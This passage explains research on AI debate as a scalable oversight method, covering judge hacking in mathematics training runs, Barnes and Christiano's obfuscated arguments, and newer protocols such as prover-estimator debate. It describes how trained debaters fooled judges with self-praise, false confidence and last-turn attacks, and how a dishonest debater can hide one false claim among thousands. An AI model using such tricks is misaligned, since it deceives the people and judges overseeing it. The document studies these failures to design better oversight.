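Alice hacked the judge when she had no opponent, and Bob hacked it when he had no word limit. Both did so in mathematics, which most people would consider a relatively safe subject because it has definite answers and rarely provokes strong feelings.

Debaters in training search for mistakes that the judge rarely made before, so excluding the questions that the judge gets wrong isn't enough. For example, a judge that does well on ordinary solutions might still fail when a solution includes praise for itself in the judge's own voice. A designer who tested the judge only before training would have little reason to expect this failure.

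These tricks, such as capital letters, false confidence and imaginary approval, would also work as well in a debate about history as in one about geometry. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to find correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few questions where exploiting the judge is rewarded could teach the model a habit that spreads to all the others.

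This weakens the case for relying on subject restriction alone, but not for combining it with other measures. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with an answer key and see that something had gone wrong. On a subject without an answer key, the same runs would have looked like steady progress because Alice's reward was rising.

### When the judge has to solve the problem itself

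Debate is supposed to save the judge work by narrowing a dispute to one small step. DeepMind's rules removed some of this advantage because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and an error in one step doesn't settle that.

Suppose Alice simplifies the fraction 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, and gets 1/4. Bob can easily show this method is wrong, since it would also turn 13/34 into 1/4. But 16/64 does equal 1/4. Once the judge knows it can't trust Alice's method, it has to work out the answer independently. That is easy for a fraction, but the judge may not be able to do it for a hard problem, which is why it needed a debate.

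In one of DeepMind's debates, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no numbers allowed by the problem give that sum. The judge confirmed this, then tried several methods to find the true minimum, but none worked. It ruled against Alice because her solution depended on a false step. The verdict was right, but the same reasoning could reject a correct answer, since a false step sometimes leads to one, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

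Designers could tell the judge to reward sound reasoning instead of a correct answer, so that one serious flaw would decide the debate. But then Alice could give a correct answer and still lose because her explanation was slightly careless, and Bob's complaints about skipped steps and ambiguous wording would probably succeed more often.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's model fixed and rewarded Bob according to the correct answers. Bob learned fairly well when his task was to say whether her solution was right, but he improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been hard to persuade, or that its verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from. A better critic won't help much if the judge doesn't respond to good criticism.

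### Why similar experiments had different results

Another group ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found much more judge hacking. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition mathematics and used the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate and did better than one trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

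Kenton and colleagues think the main difference was the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its developers had to make the task harder by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 570 words). When a model has little left to learn about the problems, becoming more persuasive may be an easier way to earn more reward.

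Length may also have contributed, since the Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens in each turn, nearly four times DeepMind's highest limit. If so, a length limit has to be quite tight to prevent this kind of hacking. But the two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, and the Qwen results come from a single set of runs, so it is unclear how much length mattered.

The solver improved while the judge got worse, and the calculation about rewards suggests how this could happen. If the judge approves 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but right answers still earn more on average. The danger is that further training will remove this difference.

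Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that a critic helped but making the critic more persuasive added almost nothing. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every combination. The researchers didn't train any models, but imitated training by giving more weight to the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge.

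This method is called best-of-*n*. It works as if the debater drew *n* options at random from its collection and used the one the judge liked most. If there are *N* options and the judge ranks one of them *r*th from the bottom, the chance of using that option is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 options and *n* = 10, the debater has an 18% chance of choosing the judge's favourite, compared with 2% if it chose at random. It has a 65% chance of choosing one of the judge's top five.

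On the programming questions, favouring the solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy unless a critic was added. Selecting the best critiques as well made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three kinds of question, although the researchers say their method can't detect small effects.

To check whether debate helped only because it involved more text, they also gave a solver without a critic as much extra room to reason as the longest critique and reply had used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but worse on formal proofs. So the content of the debate, not just its length, seems to have mattered for the programming and visual puzzles.

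Unlike Arcadia Alignment's results, DeepMind's preliminary experiments suggest that the critic needs to improve during training. When Alice trained against a critic that never changed, she did no better than without one, and possibly worse. The results most likely differ because training gives Alice far more opportunity to discover what a fixed critic misses than choosing among 50 existing solutions does. Choosing can't produce a trick that isn't already in one of the solutions. It also treats each question separately, while a model in training can find a trick on one question and use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment's results therefore don't show that a fixed critic, or one without a tight word limit, will remain safe during long training.

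### What this can't tell us about human judges

DeepMind's word limits corrected a weakness of one AI model, and people have different weaknesses. A person would probably not be persuaded by a solution that included its own applause, but might stop reading carefully after a few pages, so there is no reason to think 150 words is the right limit for people. The debaters and the judge were also similar models with similar training, so the judge may have followed their arguments more easily than a person would follow those of a much more capable system.

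On contested questions, a strict length limit could even help the misleading side. A debater can claim that "rent control keeps homes affordable" in five words, and needs no further explanation if the judge already agrees. The opponent needs more words, and some evidence, to explain that rent control may protect existing tenants while making it harder for others to find a home. A competition problem doesn't create this imbalance, because the judge has no prior opinion about the answer.

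Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether a limit was working. They can't calculate the MCC without knowing which answers are right, and people disagree about the answers to many political and moral questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller debaters and a smaller judge, then using a more powerful AI model's verdicts in place of the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge. But if the same misleading arguments fool both models, their verdicts will agree and the training will appear to have succeeded.

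## Long arguments whose errors nobody can locate

Structured rounds work when the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. In the prime-counting debates, Bob could work out which half of the range Alice had miscounted, so he could lead the judge to a claim small enough to check. But OpenAI's researchers found that a dishonest debater could often follow the rules and still win by building an argument in which nobody, including that debater, knew which step was false.

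Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but:

- Only a small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- It has so many steps that searching without clues is unlikely to find a false one.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In an obfuscated argument, every step may be clear, relevant and under 250 characters, and the debater may answer every question about it. Obfuscation differs from evasion, in which a debater avoids a question, and from excessive length, in which the opponent knows what is wrong but has no room to say it. Extra turns wouldn't help the honest debater, who can't point to a specific error.

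The judge can't simply reject every argument that one debater calls obfuscated, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound one.

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender says | The steps are very probably all right | The steps are very probably all right |
| What the critic says | There is a mistake, but I can't find it | There is a mistake, but I can't find it |
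| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is always correct | It is almost always correct |

The honest debater could escape this problem by convincing the judge that a critic would be able to find any real mistake. But this may be untrue, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only from experience that she can't put into words.

### Knowing that a number has factors without finding them

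In arithmetic, people can often be sure a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. This calculation doesn't require finding the factors 3 and 5. Stronger tests of this kind work quickly even on numbers too large to factor in practice.

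Barnes and Christiano give the example of a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could always pick the half that contains a factor, she would find it in about a thousand rounds of halving, and would have solved a problem that much of cryptography assumes is too hard to solve. If she says that the dishonest debater's argument contains a mistake she can't locate, he can say the same about her proof.

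Barnes and Christiano offer this example only as a simple illustration and don't think it would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence for her argument. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on searching for factors.

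### Hiding one false claim among a thousand

Their other example uses formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. So if A is true, her second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true.

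Alice can then split each claim again, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. She supports "A" with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". She supports "A implies F" in the same way, using C. Again, only one of the four claims is false.

| If | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
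| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Alice uses "B implies A" instead of "B" so that a true claim always splits into two true claims. A false claim splits into one true and one false, so the number of false claims stays at one however often she repeats the process. After ten levels, she has 1,024 (2¹⁰) claims. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 to have an even chance.

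If a judge thinks Alice has a 50% chance of being right and then finds ten random claims to be true, the judge should raise that estimate only to 50.2%. Letting Bob choose where to look doesn't help if he has to guess which half contains the mistake, because he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row.

The trick fails if Alice picks statements whose truth Bob knows. He would need only ten facts to find the false claim, starting with whether A is true. Alice therefore needs statements that Bob can't settle, though she doesn't need to be able to settle them herself.

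Every claim here is in precise logical notation, so formal language alone doesn't prevent obfuscation. A complete proof in Lean would prevent it, because Alice can't prove the false claim and her proof would have a gap there, even if she could prove the other 1,023. But someone would have to write out and check the whole proof, and with forty levels instead of ten, there would be more than a trillion claims.

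### The same trick in ordinary language

In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater might say. She then supports this claim with another one chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, she either happens to be defending something true or has been allowed to assume so many false things that her answer is easy to defend.

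As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could make long arguments whose errors nobody could locate for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Other researchers had worried that debaters with limited computing power might not find the best moves. The new finding was that people could often create such situations on purpose, in plain English.

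Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. At the end of a branch, the debaters might disagree only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to ask.

The researchers had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the mistakes in these arguments. If some could, a stronger opponent might too, and the problem would be smaller than it looked. But it could also be larger, because people may not be naturally good at writing obfuscated arguments and AI systems could be better at it.

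Readers asked whether the honest debater could start a debate about the argument's suspicious structure. This would be difficult because an expert's suspicion often comes from experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy, but that feeling is hard to break into steps a judge can check.

### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The theorem that debate can answer any question in PSPACE assumes that Bob can always find Alice's mistake, however much computing this takes. Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that debaters would understand hard problems in some clever way of their own, and could explain whichever part the judge needed to see.

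Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If debaters can compute only as much as an ordinary fast program, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, where a fast program that may use random numbers can check a written proof of the answer. With enough computing power to check a proof that long, the debaters could skip the debate, write out their whole arguments and have an AI model trained to imitate a human judge check them.

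This leaves two kinds of argument that a judge can trust. One is small enough that the debaters would find even a single mistake. The other is robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong, in which case a few random checks would probably find one. If a false conclusion requires a quarter of the steps to be wrong, ten random checks have about a 94% chance of finding a wrong step, compared with 1% in the logic example.

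Many important decisions probably can't be justified in either way. An experienced engineer might look at the plans for a bridge and be 90% sure it is safe. An argument that a layperson could check step by step might need thousands of claims, none of which the engineer considered in making her judgement. She might also be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it, because her expertise is in bridges and not in that argument.

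Barnes and Christiano concluded that designers must either restrict debates to arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned without making it argue for each answer. Later protocols mostly take the first approach.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires Alice to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The judge then looks only at the step that Bob disputes. This prevents obfuscation because Alice can't leave any claim unsupported. Bob might have to check 1,024 steps, but this is easy for an AI system because each step is simple.

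The honest debater can always argue her side with about as much computing as it takes to solve the problem and write out the reasoning, even if her opponent has unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument's length.

A second version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, and she says 75%. If Bob objects, a group of human raters judges whether the flaw is there. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

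The second version also needs the argument to be robust. In a long argument, tiny errors about how people would judge each step can add up to a wrong answer. The theorem uses a number *K* to limit this:

change in the probability of the final answer < *K* × largest change in any human judgement

The number of human judgements required grows with *K*². Even if *K* is 1, the constants in the written protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and designers of a practical system would presumably accept a rougher estimate, but the number could still be large. The theorem guarantees that, with the required judgements, the side with the right answer wins at least 60% of the time. Designers can raise that rate by repeating the debate.

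The greatest drawback is that a debater must write out its whole argument, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls a significant sacrifice. An AI that writes code would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and prepare an answer to every plausible objection. In an ordinary debate, it would explain only the part that the other debater challenged.

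### Letting the critic say "I don't know where"

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice split up her argument as she goes, but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Bob instead estimates how likely each of her smaller claims is to be true, and Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and at the last level a human judgement shows who was right.

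Alice gains points by correctly predicting how Bob's estimates will turn out to be wrong. Her score in each round depends on how his estimate for a claim compares with what his estimates for its parts imply. Later rounds are worth more, so if Bob starts with a bad estimate and corrects it halfway through, an honest Alice gains more from the correction than she lost before it.

The logic example shows why obfuscation stops working. Alice defends F by claiming "A" and "A implies F". Bob says that F is false, that each of her claims has a 50% chance of being true, and that exactly one of them is true. These estimates are consistent with each other. To score against him, Alice has to say which 50% is too low, which she can't do without knowing whether A is true, so Bob now wins if neither debater knows where the mistake is.

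This can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a sound argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob claims that exactly one step is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Alice knows he is wrong, but she can only show that his estimate for any one step is off by 0.1 percentage points. Bob could have given the same estimates against an obfuscated argument, so rules that reject the obfuscated argument must also reject hers.

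For an honest Alice to win, her argument therefore has to be stable. If *ε* is the highest chance that any one of her claims is wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. In the example with 1,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 1,000, because one randomly placed mistake is enough to change the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. The majority would disappear only if at least 15 of the 60 were wrong. If a random 15 were wrong, each of the 60 would have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. The table shows what this means for a judge who checks ten of the supporting claims at random, if just enough of them are false to change the conclusion.

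| Argument | False claims needed to change the conclusion | *ρ* | Chance of finding one in ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 necessary steps | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 60 of 90 studies support the drug | 15 of 60 | 4 | 96% |

Alice needs only one stable argument that she can complete, even if many unstable ones exist. Training should teach her to look for one. If she uses an unstable argument, the debate may reject a correct answer. But an honest Bob can still beat a wrong answer on average, whether or not Alice's argument is stable.

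The guarantee has practical limits. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. The computing power allowed for Bob also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so a single split into 90 studies is infeasible.

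The earlier version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the chance that a claim is true given the other claims, when it should have used the chance for each claim separately. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the correction appears in a revision dated July 2026. The mistake doesn't count against the corrected theorem, but it shows how hard it can be to find errors in a long argument.

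### Objecting to fragile arguments

The newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes the restriction on arguments explicit. Alice lists her claims, says which are true and combines them using a rule agreed in advance. If Bob can show by calculation that the conclusion depends too much on a few claims, Alice loses immediately. For example, if 50 of 99 studies support her, a single mistake would be enough to change the majority. If her argument passes this test, Bob picks a claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that claim.

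Bob doesn't have to know which claims are false, or even estimate how likely each one is. If Alice's answer is wrong, he has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of choosing a false claim at each level. Over *d* levels, his chance of reaching a mistake is therefore at least

1 ÷ *ρ*ᵈ

Suppose each claim depends on 99 others, over three levels. A full check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, claims. If *ρ* is 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least 1 in 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it. In the logic example, each level has two necessary claims, so *ρ* is 2. Over ten levels, his chance of catching a false answer in one debate is 1 in 1,024, which is no better than choosing from the full list at random.

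This guarantee applies to each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Bob's honest strategy also works whatever Alice does, which should make training more stable.

A similar condition appears in other work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with one system that proves its answer to the judge. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this works if the answer would survive errors in a small share of the judgements it depends on. It also works if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, but there is little reason to expect human judgements to do so.

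### Whether it happens in real debates

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about hidden stories. Unlike OpenAI's structured physics debates, theirs included quotations, and the judge asked questions. OpenAI was also looking for the limits of debate, while Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether it could help with a realistic task.

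The result is encouraging for questions that a few quotations can settle, but it provides little evidence about long arguments. The sessions averaged about 1,000 words, too short for hundreds of supporting claims. A false claim about a story is also fairly easy to locate, because the honest debater can check it against the text.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges report how confident they are, so that they can stay near 50% when a debate is too confusing. If necessary, judges could decide only when one side has proved its case. This would protect them from being confidently wrong, but they could no longer treat an opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that none exists, and much of debate's advantage depends on doing so.

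The newer protocols still need to be tested on real AI systems. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to use their ideas to train language models. They recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that she always faces a critic who has adapted to her latest strategy. The recent experiments with mathematics problems don't provide this test, because the critic could read the whole solution and the main danger was a judge who believed bad criticism.

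### Recognising a safe argument

If a computer can check every step of Alice's argument, designers can easily see whether she has written it out completely. When the argument is in ordinary language, someone has to decide whether each step is simple enough to count as one. An engineer might accept "the beam can carry the load" as a single step, while a layperson might need fifty more.

Stability is easy to calculate once everyone agrees how the claims combine. A bridge that needs all five of its supports has a *ρ* of 5, while one that can stand on any three has a *ρ* of about 1.7. In most debates, though, nobody has stated the rule for combining the claims, and Alice has a reason to make a fragile argument look robust. She might present the ten safety papers from the earlier example as separate pieces of evidence, without mentioning the theory they share.

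Bob can object that her list leaves out the claim that the theory is true. Adding it doesn't make the argument much less stable, because it is only one more claim to check. The danger is that neither Bob nor the judge notices the omission, and the calculation, though correct, applies to an incomplete argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions fall into two groups. A mathematical claim depends on every step of its proof, but Lean can check the proof. Scientific claims often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, so they could be stable. Debaters could use formal proofs for the first group and prover-estimator debate for the second.

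Some important questions don't fit into either group. The claim "This program has no security holes" is false if there is even one hole, but a full answer also depends on how people will use the program, which is hard to state formally. An honest debater may be right about such a program and still have only a fragile argument. Sometimes designers can solve this by changing the program, for example by adding separate layers of protection so that one hole isn't enough for an attacker. The honest debater can then make a more stable argument for a more modest claim, that no single mistake will be disastrous.
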